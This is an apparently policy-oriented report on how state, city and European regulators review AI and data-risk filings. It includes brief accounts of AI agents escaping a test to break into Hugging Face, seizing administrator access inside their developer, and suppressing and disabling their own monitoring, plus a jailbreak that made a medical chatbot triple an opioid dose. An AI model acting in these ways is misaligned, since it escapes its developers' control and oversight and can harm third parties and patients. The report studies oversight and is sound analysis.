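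Anthropic published a different proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. A deadline would then matter even more. If models had to wait until the tests were finished, a slow regulator would hold up safe ones, and developers would press Congress to let them through. If developers could release a model before then, the government would lose its power to block it in the same busy weeks as before.

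Most of these plans would take years to build, so the order in which Congress acts matters. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan points out that Congress could do that in a day, whereas CAISI still lacks agreed methods for measuring some of the main risks, such as loss of control. If Congress overrode the state laws first, companies could stop filing with California and New York before any federal reviewer was ready to take over. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had, for instance, evaluated every covered developer. That would also give the companies a reason to lobby for CAISI's budget.

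### Delay, capture and local knowledge

Insurers have complained that shared review is slow. In July 2025, NAMIC told the NAIC that, in its members' experience, the shared reviewers tended to take longer than the states, despite the 30-day target. It also feared that the monthly limit on requests would delay filings. But a state's speed is a poor benchmark if its staff don't understand the model. The database should also save time when an insurer files the same model in a second state. The monthly limit matters for small states that want many reviews, and the NAIC gives priority to states that have asked for fewer in the past six months. Frontier AI filings are less urgent because they don't hold up releases.

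Capture by industry is a more serious worry. If every state relies on the same reviewers, a company that wants a lenient review has only one team to win over. The industry also pays most of the NAIC's costs. But the NAIC's staff have resisted pressure at least once. NAMIC asked them to stop requiring a rational explanation for each variable, arguing that this introduced subjective bias. All five people who left notes in the margin of the draft checklist wanted to keep the requirement. More importantly, winning over the NAIC's reviewers would not get a model approved, because each state decides for itself and can review the model again.

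A national regulator would lack that safeguard if Congress ended the states' role. Khan worries most about who writes the tests, because CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their measurements. A neutral law could then enforce the industry's idea of what is dangerous. CAISI would also need to hire people from the laboratories, since few others know how to test frontier models, and some of those hires would want to return. Conflict-of-interest rules, published methods and outside checks of those methods would help.

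Supporters of a national regulator can reply that a small office is easier to capture than a large one. In McCarty's model, an agency that knows less defers more, and a state office with no engineers knows very little. That is a good reason to give CAISI money and experts, but a poor reason to remove the states' power to sue. The Minerals Management Service, a national regulator with technical staff, approved BP's spill plan, and it would have been useful to have another body able to object.

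NAMIC more broadly advised the states to rebuild their own staff, because legal responsibility stays with the states. It also warned the NAIC that building national expertise could blur the line between supporting regulators and doing their job. White, Johnston and Thompson (2025), in *Summary of Comments on the Proposed 2026 NAIC Budget*, replied for the NAIC that its staff serve regulators at the regulators' direction and do not supervise insurers. This is formally correct, but a state with nobody who can question the staff's report may simply adopt it. Each state therefore needs at least one person who can read a technical report critically, even if that person could not have written it.

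Local knowledge matters in insurance partly because states want different things from the same model. In the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force August 11, 2025, Minutes* (2025), officials disagree about what an insurer should do when it is missing some data on a customer. Pennsylvania had drafted a rule requiring insurers to ask the customer. A Florida official said asking every consumer about every item was unworkable. A national reviewer would have to pick one answer for both states, whereas the NAIC's staff can describe how the model treats missing data and leave the choice to each state.

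There is also a case for state review of hiring software and companion chatbots, where states have different laws and much of the evidence comes from local workers, families and clinics. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in Florida as in Pennsylvania. For frontier models, a state mainly adds its willingness to act. In November 2026 California took OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face break-in while the White House was still pressing for lighter rules. A single national regulator would have made that decision once for the whole country.

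## What happened when state and city agencies received AI submissions

When California took OpenAI to court, developers had been required to submit safety filings to the state for ten months, and New York City had been enforcing its rules on bias audits of hiring software for more than three years. Utah and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) have also had to judge what companies told them about AI systems. These cases are few and differ widely, but each shows what an agency looked at, what it caught and who caught what it missed.

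### New York City's bias audits

New York City's consumer agency, which oversees the bias audits that employers must post online, has the simplest task of the four. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

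According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary of the comptroller's findings, the agency reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and flagged one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems that the agency had missed.

This was little more than a completeness check. A reviewer has to see whether the audit is less than a year old, was done by someone independent, and includes the required ratios. The comptroller's staff had the same documents as the agency and no access to the software, so the gap between their findings probably comes from how carefully each side read. According to Employsome, a website for employers, the agency had not used the technical staff at the city's technology office.

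The agency also relied on complaints, but it received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline with 12 calls about the law, operators sent only three to the right place. Bad routing can't explain the low number, because even if three-quarters of real complaints also went astray, people would have made only about eight in a city with millions of jobs. The larger reason is that applicants often don't know that software has rejected them. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

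Researchers had run into the same obstacle earlier. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. It's tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law, but the researchers explain why nobody can say that. An employer needs an audit only if its software substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the agency's rules, this means that the employer does one of the following:

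- It relies on the software's score alone.
- It gives the score more weight than any other factor.
- It uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two shops buy the same résumé-scoring tool. The first gives the score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, so it must publish an audit, while the second weighs them equally and doesn't have to. An outsider who finds no audit on the second shop's website can't tell whether the shop is obeying the law, ignoring it or not using software at all. The agency could tell little more, because the law gave it no power to demand the records that would show which was true.

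Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit to themselves. A bias audit reports an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7. Federal officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city could collect at most $547,500 for a year of violations ($1,500 a day), and a discrimination suit can cost much more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that a company's lawyers may therefore consider breaking the law "less risky" than publishing the audit. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8, but they are weak evidence about the tools in use if employers withhold bad results.

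Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since employers don't have to audit their human recruiters.

Even a careful official would have missed one kind of problem. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between a ratio for each job and a ratio for all jobs together, and that its worked example seems to merge the data even across employers. An invented company shows why this matters:

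| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packers | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Engineers | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 130 of 300 (43%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.08 |

The tool selects women for engineering jobs half as often as men. This doesn't show in the combined figures because most of the women applied for the job that is easier to get. The company could publish only the combined figures, which look slightly favorable to women, and an official with a checklist would approve them. It would take a statistician to spot the problem the first time, but if the city then rewrote its guidance to require a ratio for each job, the official could check for that from then on.

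Other gaps would take more than a new template to fix. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and reach different results for the same tool, and the agency would have no basis for choosing between them.

The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures, better routing of complaints and more reviews on its own initiative. These changes should fix the careless reading, but they won't help with employers who have decided the law doesn't apply to them. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring algorithms affect employees.

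### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still struck her, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and that its officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had meant to play all of it and that a bad internet connection may have interfered. The firm also found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, but the staff who met the officials did not mention it.

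The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

DMV officials reached that decision by comparing what Cruise had shown them with what another agency knew and seeing that the two accounts disagreed. They did not have to understand the taxi's software. This consistency check worked because Cruise was reporting the same crash to more than one government body. The case is probably the best evidence so far for letting California and New York compare their files on frontier developers.

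The check had force because Cruise could lose its permit to drive. Cruise also paid a $112,500 penalty to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and a $500,000 federal criminal fine. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company and could easily have absorbed these sums, but losing the right to drive was harder to absorb. SB 53 gives no official comparable power over a frontier developer.

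The DMV did much worse before the crash, when it granted Cruise its permits without finding out how the car would behave if it hit someone and couldn't tell where the person was. An experienced bus driver would have thought to ask about this, as would a roboticist.

The department's newer rules, proposed in April 2025, partly fill that gap by requiring a safety case in a company's application. The application goes to the department's own permit staff, so a licensing agency now has to assess the substance of an engineering argument. Three organizations full of engineers let the Nimrod aircraft's safety case through with hazards still marked "open". Permit staff can at least refuse a document with unfinished entries. After a crash, they can also compare what happened with what the company wrote and hold the company to it.

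### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried something closer to independent testing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which legislators created in 2024, can relax state rules for companies trying new uses of AI and negotiates the conditions. In January 2026, the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health startup, to let an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can work alone on that class.

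A condition like this suits a small office because the staff can wait for the doctors' findings instead of judging Doctronic's evidence themselves. But 250 cases may be too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the system made a dangerous error once in every 200 renewals, there would be a 29% chance that none turned up in the first 250 (0.995^250 ≈ 0.29). At one error in 1,000, the chance would be 78%. Utah would need further checks after the system starts working alone, and would need to know who pays the doctors who do them.

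Doctronic's best-known evidence was a comparison in which its system agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. People go to urgent care with new complaints, whereas the danger in a renewal is that an old prescription has become unsafe, perhaps because the patient's kidneys are failing or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with it. The state could therefore learn little from the comparison about how often the system would notice such problems.

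Utah's medical licensing board, most of whose members are doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch. The state shouldn't treat the board as neutral, since a $4 automated renewal might take work from doctors. The complaint about timing is harder to dismiss, because the board and the AI office both belong to Utah's Department of Commerce, and the board's members could have told the AI office in an afternoon which drugs worried them.

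Researchers at the security company Mindgard reported that they had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. The pilot excludes OxyContin, so this doesn't show that any Utah patient was in danger, but it suggests that the office could have required a test before signing in which someone was hired to spend a week trying to trick the system.

### SB 53 in its first year

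The public does not know what Cal OES has received under SB 53. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the office's web page for the law, describes a secure portal for incident reports and summaries on internal use but gives no count of either. If the five to eight large developers kept to the default schedule, they sent 15 to 24 summaries for the first three quarters of 2026. The office's first annual report is not due until January 2027.

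The portal belongs to the state's cybersecurity center, whose staff know how to handle reports of break-ins. That experience helps them judge whether a company guards its model weights well, but it is much less useful for judging tests for biological weapons risks. The center also can't circulate the summaries for advice, because the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the office to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know.

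In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that the agents reached five customer datasets. California decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported.

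The decision is easy to follow on most parts of the definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage came nowhere near a billion dollars. That leaves the fourth branch, which covers models that deceive their developer but makes an exception for tests that provoke the behavior and requires materially greater risk. OpenAI could say that the agents were taking a hacking test and that breaking out is not the same as deceiving. A state official could reply that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape, and that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack without the company noticing is good evidence of greater risk. An expert might have made that reply persuasive. Even so, the fourth branch is an awkward way to cover an event that any ordinary reader would call a safety incident.

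The state learned of the attack anyway because OpenAI announced it after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days and that these did not trigger the law either. Lawmakers could have written a broader law, but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

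OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law. It wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. But the company would define those incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. That definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not obviously another event in the California Attorney General's complaint, in which groups of experimental agents got administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. No third party's security failed there, although an agent that controls its developer's computers is at least as worrying as one that steals a customer's dataset. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

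### A watchdog's complaints

The public side of SB 53 has produced more. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained about OpenAI's release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for its hacking ability. Midas said that OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards at that level against a model acting against its instructions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its wording had been ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work alone for long periods.

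The state does not appear to have acted publicly on that complaint. The attorney general may have looked into it and found the wording too loose to enforce, or may not have looked into it at all. Either way, OpenAI benefited from its own vague sentence, and Halden's promise about using a model "widely" has the same problem.

In September Midas made another, simpler accusation. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of the law. The company promised to give each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks (hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the documents it published with GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

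OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the newer models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and described the May document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. Midas objects that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the July attack had just illustrated.

Before calling this a violation, a lawyer would want to know whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. If it did but didn't publish them, the dispute is about whether its transparency reports left out results that the law requires. If it didn't assign them, it plainly failed to follow its own framework. Someone could find out by sending OpenAI one letter with the question "What tier did you give GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, on what date, and who approved it?" The attorney general can subpoena OpenAI for the answer, which Midas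 can't do.

This is the clearest case so far of someone finding a possible breach of a frontier AI law by reading the filings. It took a consistency check, which two people at Cal OES could do in a day for each release. A nonprofit did the check because it isn't part of Cal OES's job.

### The lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The heading of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's old public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second lets officials ask a court to stop something that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

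Those laws have several advantages for the state. They don't require a death or a billion dollars of damage, and they apply to a model that is still in the laboratory. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and a court decides how many violations there were. If it counted one for each person whom OpenAI's statements misled, the penalty for misleading 400 people would match SB 53's $1 million cap, and OpenAI has far more customers than that in California.

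SB 53 could still have been useful, because it penalizes companies that fail to follow their published frameworks, and Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The state may have preferred laws with decades of court decisions behind them to one that no judge has interpreted. It may also have doubted that the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were the ones in its published framework.

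According to Xinhua, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had told the public about only 27. No reader of public filings could have found the others. Many of them may be minor, but the state can't yet tell without the details. The gap also makes it harder to trust the public record on other developers, whom no state has subpoenaed.

Bonta had some leverage over OpenAI that a state would not have over most companies. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, notes that Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 on conditions. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Such an agreement is easier to enforce than a framework that the company can rewrite.

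One later disclosure fits SB 53's definition better than the July attack did. Boone notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Going by OpenAI's account, nobody had designed a test to provoke this, and the fourth branch of the definition seems to describe agents that turn off their monitors. Whether OpenAI also sent a report to Cal OES is confidential. The annual report may hint at the answer, but it won't name the company.

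### What was missing

| Case | What the agency did | What it caught | Who caught the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Completeness check of 32 companies | One problem | The comptroller's staff, with at least 17 more |
| California DMV, Cruise | Consistency check after a crash | The dragging that Cruise had not mentioned | Another government agency supplied the fact |
| Utah, Doctronic | Supervised trial of each drug class | Nothing that the state has published | The medical licensing board and security researchers |
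| California, SB 53 | Received reports and summaries in confidence | Nothing that the state has published | Hugging Face, the Midas Project and Bonta's investigators |

New York City's agency failed mainly because it put in too little effort. A shortage of engineers explains little of the failure. The agency checked 32 companies in two years and reviewed them poorly. A trained clerk with a written procedure and one day a week for the work would have done better.

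No amount of effort would have brought the July attack within SB 53 or forced an employer to admit that the hiring law covered its software. Both problems came from the laws' definitions, so only someone who can change the wording can fix them. New York State can add reporting duties through DIGIT's regulations, while California has to wait for its legislature. When a duty applies only if a company says it does, as in the hiring law, drafters should at least require the company to say whether it applies, for instance by filing a one-page statement that it uses no covered tool. A false statement could then be prosecuted.

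Lack of legal power hindered agencies most when only the company had the facts. The city agency could not demand hiring records. Bonta had subpoenas but, according to the complaint, still got little from OpenAI. The DMV had less trouble because Cruise needed its permission to operate and so had a reason to hand over the video. Utah had the same leverage over Doctronic but didn't use it to get a second opinion first.

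Expertise mattered in a few narrow cases. An expert would have caught the pooled ratios in New York's guidance and the mismatch between Doctronic's urgent-care study and its renewals, and might have strengthened the argument that the July attack was reportable. Each case needed an expert for a few days, to write a rule or ask a question, and generalists could have done the rest.

The problem is almost certainly worse than this record shows, though. Anyone can see a late audit or a missing risk tier, so outsiders find it and reporters write about it. When an official accepts a bad experiment as good evidence, the mistake has no visible effect, at least for a while. If a frontier developer has already sent Cal OES a summary as weak as Halden's, only the few people with a need to know could have noticed.

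## What data protection authorities have learned from reading risk assessments

European data protection authorities have far more practice than any American state office at reading companies' assessments of their own risks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required written risk assessments since May 2018. The authorities can demand to see them, order a company to stop using people's data, and fine it, while Cal OES has none of these powers.

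### A document that usually stays with the company

The GDPR requires an organization to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Under Article 35, the organization must systematically describe what it will do with the data and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures that will reduce them. The United Kingdom kept these rules after it left the EU.

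The organization normally keeps its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in its own files. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, it must consult the authority only if the DPIA indicates that the risk would still be high after the organization's safeguards. The authority then has eight weeks to reply, or fourteen for a complicated case, and it can forbid the project.

A company can therefore avoid consultation by rating the remaining risk "medium". For *The requests for prior consultation*, Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) asked European authorities how often companies had consulted them. After almost two and a half years of the GDPR, Finland had received 90 requests, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, the United Kingdom 10, Latvia and Iceland 5 each, and Germany 1. Poland's authority had not given advice on any request, and it turned away the first one it received because of formal defects such as an incorrect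 power of attorney.

The seven countries with consultation requests had 176 in total. Supermarkets and convenience stores in Ireland alone carried out 215 DPIAs in three years, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The consultation figures are old and cover only the authorities that answered, but they suggest that very few DPIAs reach an official through consultation.

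Osiej and Czarnecki suspected that some companies avoided making requests because they feared a fine. That fits Finland and Germany, which had imposed only five and 26 fines, but the United Kingdom had imposed three and still received few requests. Osiej and Czarnecki also thought that some companies assessed their risks too poorly to notice the high ones. Even a stricter authority can't fix that by waiting for requests, so it has to ask for DPIAs itself.

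### Money and staff

In September 2022, the European Data Protection Board reported that 77% of national data protection authorities said they lacked resources. In 2024, FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that too little money and staff kept authorities from fully doing their jobs, and it expected the EU's AI Act to add to their work. The agency had interviewed 70 people from authorities in all 27 member states, according to Riehle (2024) in *GDPR in Practice*.

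Public bodies seldom say that they have enough money, so these answers are weak evidence on their own. The workload is easier to measure. EDPB (2023) described rising numbers of complaints and investigations and growing technical complexity. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and many complainants had used AI to write longer and more complicated submissions. According to a notice carried by Europrivacy, authorities across Europe face the same strain and have discussed lending resources to the one leading a cross-border case.

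Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It had €29.12 million in funding in 2025. Its staff grew from 196 at the start of 2023 to 295 at the start of 2026, compared with the two posts proposed for Cal OES. Two of the six recruitment competitions that the DPC lists for 2025 were for technologists. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* quotes a deputy commissioner as saying that AI now accounts for a quarter of the office's contact with companies.

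### Snap's chatbot

The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which has about a thousand staff, carried out one of the few reviews of an AI product's risk assessment that the public can follow from start to finish. The product was My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, in Snap's messaging app Snapchat, which had 21 million monthly users in the UK (ICO, 2023). Snap launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes what happened next.

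Snap had finished its first DPIA three days before the launch. It met the ICO on 20 April, the day after every UK user got access. The ICO then asked informally for the DPIA, and Snap declined, calling it a "live document" and offering to answer some general questions instead. On 19 May the ICO served an information notice, which is a legal demand. Snap sent its latest version a week later, followed by three earlier versions with parts blacked out, and provided unredacted copies on 5 June. The third version is dated the day the ICO served the notice, and the fourth is dated the day Snap handed it over.

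The ICO opened a formal investigation on 23 June and demanded the internal documents that the DPIAs cited. In October it sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which proposed that Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed that it complied with the law.

The early versions of Snap's risk assessment for its My AI chatbot gave one-word ratings for likelihood and severity without reasons. They didn't explain how Snap used conversations for advertising or how long it kept each type of data. They also didn't consider the risks of showing advertisements to teenagers or of collecting large amounts of sensitive information. The fourth version referred readers to Snap's data science team for the number of users. Snap's log of problems with the chatbot's answers helped the ICO establish that My AI was processing data about users' ethnicity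 and sexual orientation.

All four versions rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it "accepted". Taken at face value, this obliged Snap to consult the ICO before the launch, which it hadn't done. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that the true rating was "medium" and that nobody had noticed the mistake across the versions. The ICO accepted this but noted the contrast with Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous". Even on Snap's account, nobody there seems to have relied on the line of the DPIA that mattered most for children, a mild case of symbolic compliance.

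Snap sent a fifth DPIA on 22 November. It described step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft (which supplied the advertisements) did with each kind of message, and gave retention periods, such as 180 days for the technical data attached to a query. For each of seven risks, it explained the likelihood, the severity, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the other safeguards Snap had considered and rejected. It also covered the risks to teenagers under each of the 15 principles in the ICO's code on children's data.

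Snap changed My AI less than it changed the DPIA. In December it revised the notice that people see when they first use the chatbot, and it later let parents turn the chatbot off on a teenager's account. The fifth DPIA lists other protections for teenagers, including limits on the chatbot doing their homework and telling OpenAI's model whether a user is under 18. But Snap had already told the ICO in July that it passed on users' age group.

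The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024, thirteen months after its first meeting with Snap. It found that Snap had complied as of 22 November 2023, when My AI had been running for 268 days. It made no final finding that the first four versions of the DPIA had broken the law. The ICO imposed no penalty because it had proposed an order to write a proper DPIA, and Snap had written one by the time of the decision.

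The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) presents the case as a warning to the industry to deal with such risks before launching products. A company could also read the case as permission to launch first and write the full assessment when asked.

### What the reviewers had to know

Most of the ICO's objections needed a patient reader, and a few needed someone who understood the business.

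| The ICO's objection | How a reviewer could have found it |
|---|---|
| High remaining risk to teenagers, but no consultation | Read the rating, then read Article 36 |
| No clear retention period for each type of data | Use a checklist |
| A warning against sharing sensitive information, listed as a safeguard, had gone from the first-use notice | Open the app |
| The first two versions called the risks worse for teenagers but offered them no extra safeguards | Compare two parts of the same document |
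| Unnamed internal policies had all but removed a risk | Ask to see the policies |
| No account of how conversations fed advertising | Know how online advertising works |
| No thought about how a chatbot differs from a search box | Know what people tell chatbots |
| No assessment of whether teenagers would understand what the AI did with their data | Know how the service works, and know some teenagers |

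None of this required the skills of someone who has trained a model. The ICO's technical knowledge helped it ask better questions about OpenAI's role in the service, but a privacy lawyer who had used a chatbot for a month could have raised every objection in the table.

Machine-learning knowledge would have mattered more for the questions the ICO didn't decide. For instance, Snap concluded that people would probably be more tentative with My AI than with older services and so wouldn't overshare. The ICO recorded that Snap had considered the point but expressly declined to say whether it was right. It did the same with Snap's legal grounds for using the data and Snap's reasons for keeping it so long. The ICO based its decision on documents, a witness statement and a hearing, and the decision mentions no test of the chatbot.

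English case law partly explains this restraint. The High Court has held that a DPIA requires reasonable judgment based on reasonable inquiry, and that an organization fails if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. So the ICO was judging whether Snap had done a proper assessment, and didn't have to agree with its conclusions. The ICO asked for the reasoning behind every rating, which went well beyond checking for completeness but stopped short of a full substantive assessment.

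Some testing would have required few resources. If My AI had given a 13-year-old user dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100, an official who held 300 conversations from a test account would have had about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). At ten minutes each, the conversations would have taken 50 hours. The official would have needed a script, a phone and perhaps a statistician's advice on the number of conversations.

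### Ireland's slow inquiries and faster conversations

On 12 September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced a formal inquiry into whether Google had met any duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, the model behind several of its products in 2023 (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The lawyers first have to settle whether Google owed a DPIA, so the inquiry is more than a completeness check. More than two years later, the DPC doesn't appear to have announced a decision, and its annual report doesn't list the case among the inquiries that reached a key stage in 2025. Google had moved on to its Gemini models before the inquiry began.

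The DPC opened an inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models. It was still gathering information at the end of that year, after several rounds of questions.

The Data Protection Commission gets quicker results by talking to companies before they launch. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. From 2021 to 2025, staff reviewed about 180 AI products and services this way, assessing thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these reviews ended in recommendations.

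In March 2025, LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train AI models on its European members' data from November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn cut the range of data and the number of years it would use, improved its protections for members under 18, and added filters to keep out sensitive material, such as posts in trade union groups. Meta had paused similar plans in June 2024 at the DPC's request, and resumed the discussion in February 2025 with new documents. It then gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form. The DPC stresses that it has not approved either company's training, and it required both to report on how well their safeguards work.

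The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) reports that several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that people's AI agents could read. After the DPC objected, they committed not to.

A reviewer could object to that plan without understanding neural networks. Holding a company to its commitment is harder, because someone has to look at the training data or the software that selects it. LinkedIn will evaluate its own filters, and an official who receives the evaluation will face much the same problem as a DIGIT lawyer reading about Halden's 400 trials.

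Companies listen partly because the DPC can punish them. It has fined companies €4.04 billion since 2018, and in June 2025 it fined Ireland's Department of Social Protection €550,000 over its use of facial scans for a public services card. Among other things, it found that the department's DPIA lacked details that the GDPR requires. Collecting fines takes much longer than imposing them, because a court has to confirm each one and companies appeal the big ones. In 2025 the DPC imposed about €531 million in fines and collected €125,000. Courts can also suspend its orders. TikTok persuaded the High Court to suspend one that would have stopped its transfers of European users' data to China, and the DPC has appealed.

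That TikTok case also involved a false statement, which the DPC didn't catch despite its nearly 300 staff and power of inspection. TikTok said throughout the inquiry that it stored no European users' data on servers in China, and that staff there only viewed it remotely. In April 2025 it told the DPC that some European data had been stored on Chinese servers after all, which TikTok says it had only just discovered. By then the DPC had already sent its draft decision to other European authorities. The DPC opened a second inquiry and inspected TikTok's offices that November.

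### The assessor who found Facebook's controls effective

The United States has instead tried requiring a company to hire an outside assessor. In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy program and have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments.

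In December 2015 a newspaper reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using Facebook data that a researcher named Aleksandr Kogan had collected through a personality quiz. The quiz gathered information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook, which later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million, told those involved to delete the data but did not notify the FTC.

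PwC's next assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had been effective enough throughout that period to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. A redacted copy became public in April 2018, a month after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke.

PwC could write this and still comply with the order, which required it to assess whether the company's controls were working. Facebook's management listed the controls and asserted that they were effective, and PwC tested that assertion. Suppose one control was that every outside developer must accept Facebook's terms before getting any data. An assessor could pick 40 developers, find 40 acceptances and report that the control worked, without having to test whether developers were passing data on. Kogan had also accepted terms, and Facebook complained that he then broke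 them.

The order also gave the assessor no express right to hear about known breaches. Facebook had to send only the first report to the FTC automatically. It kept the later ones and had to produce them within ten days if the FTC asked. Like auditors elsewhere, PwC worked for a client that chose and paid it, although the FTC had to approve the choice.

The FTC changed these terms in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of the order. Under the revised order, the assessor has to base its findings mainly on its own sampling and testing instead of management's assertions. The FTC can remove the assessor, and Facebook must not mislead it. Facebook must also notify both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy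 program. The company had changed in the meantime, so the new terms don't explain all of the difference, but an assessor required to do its own testing is much more likely to find problems.

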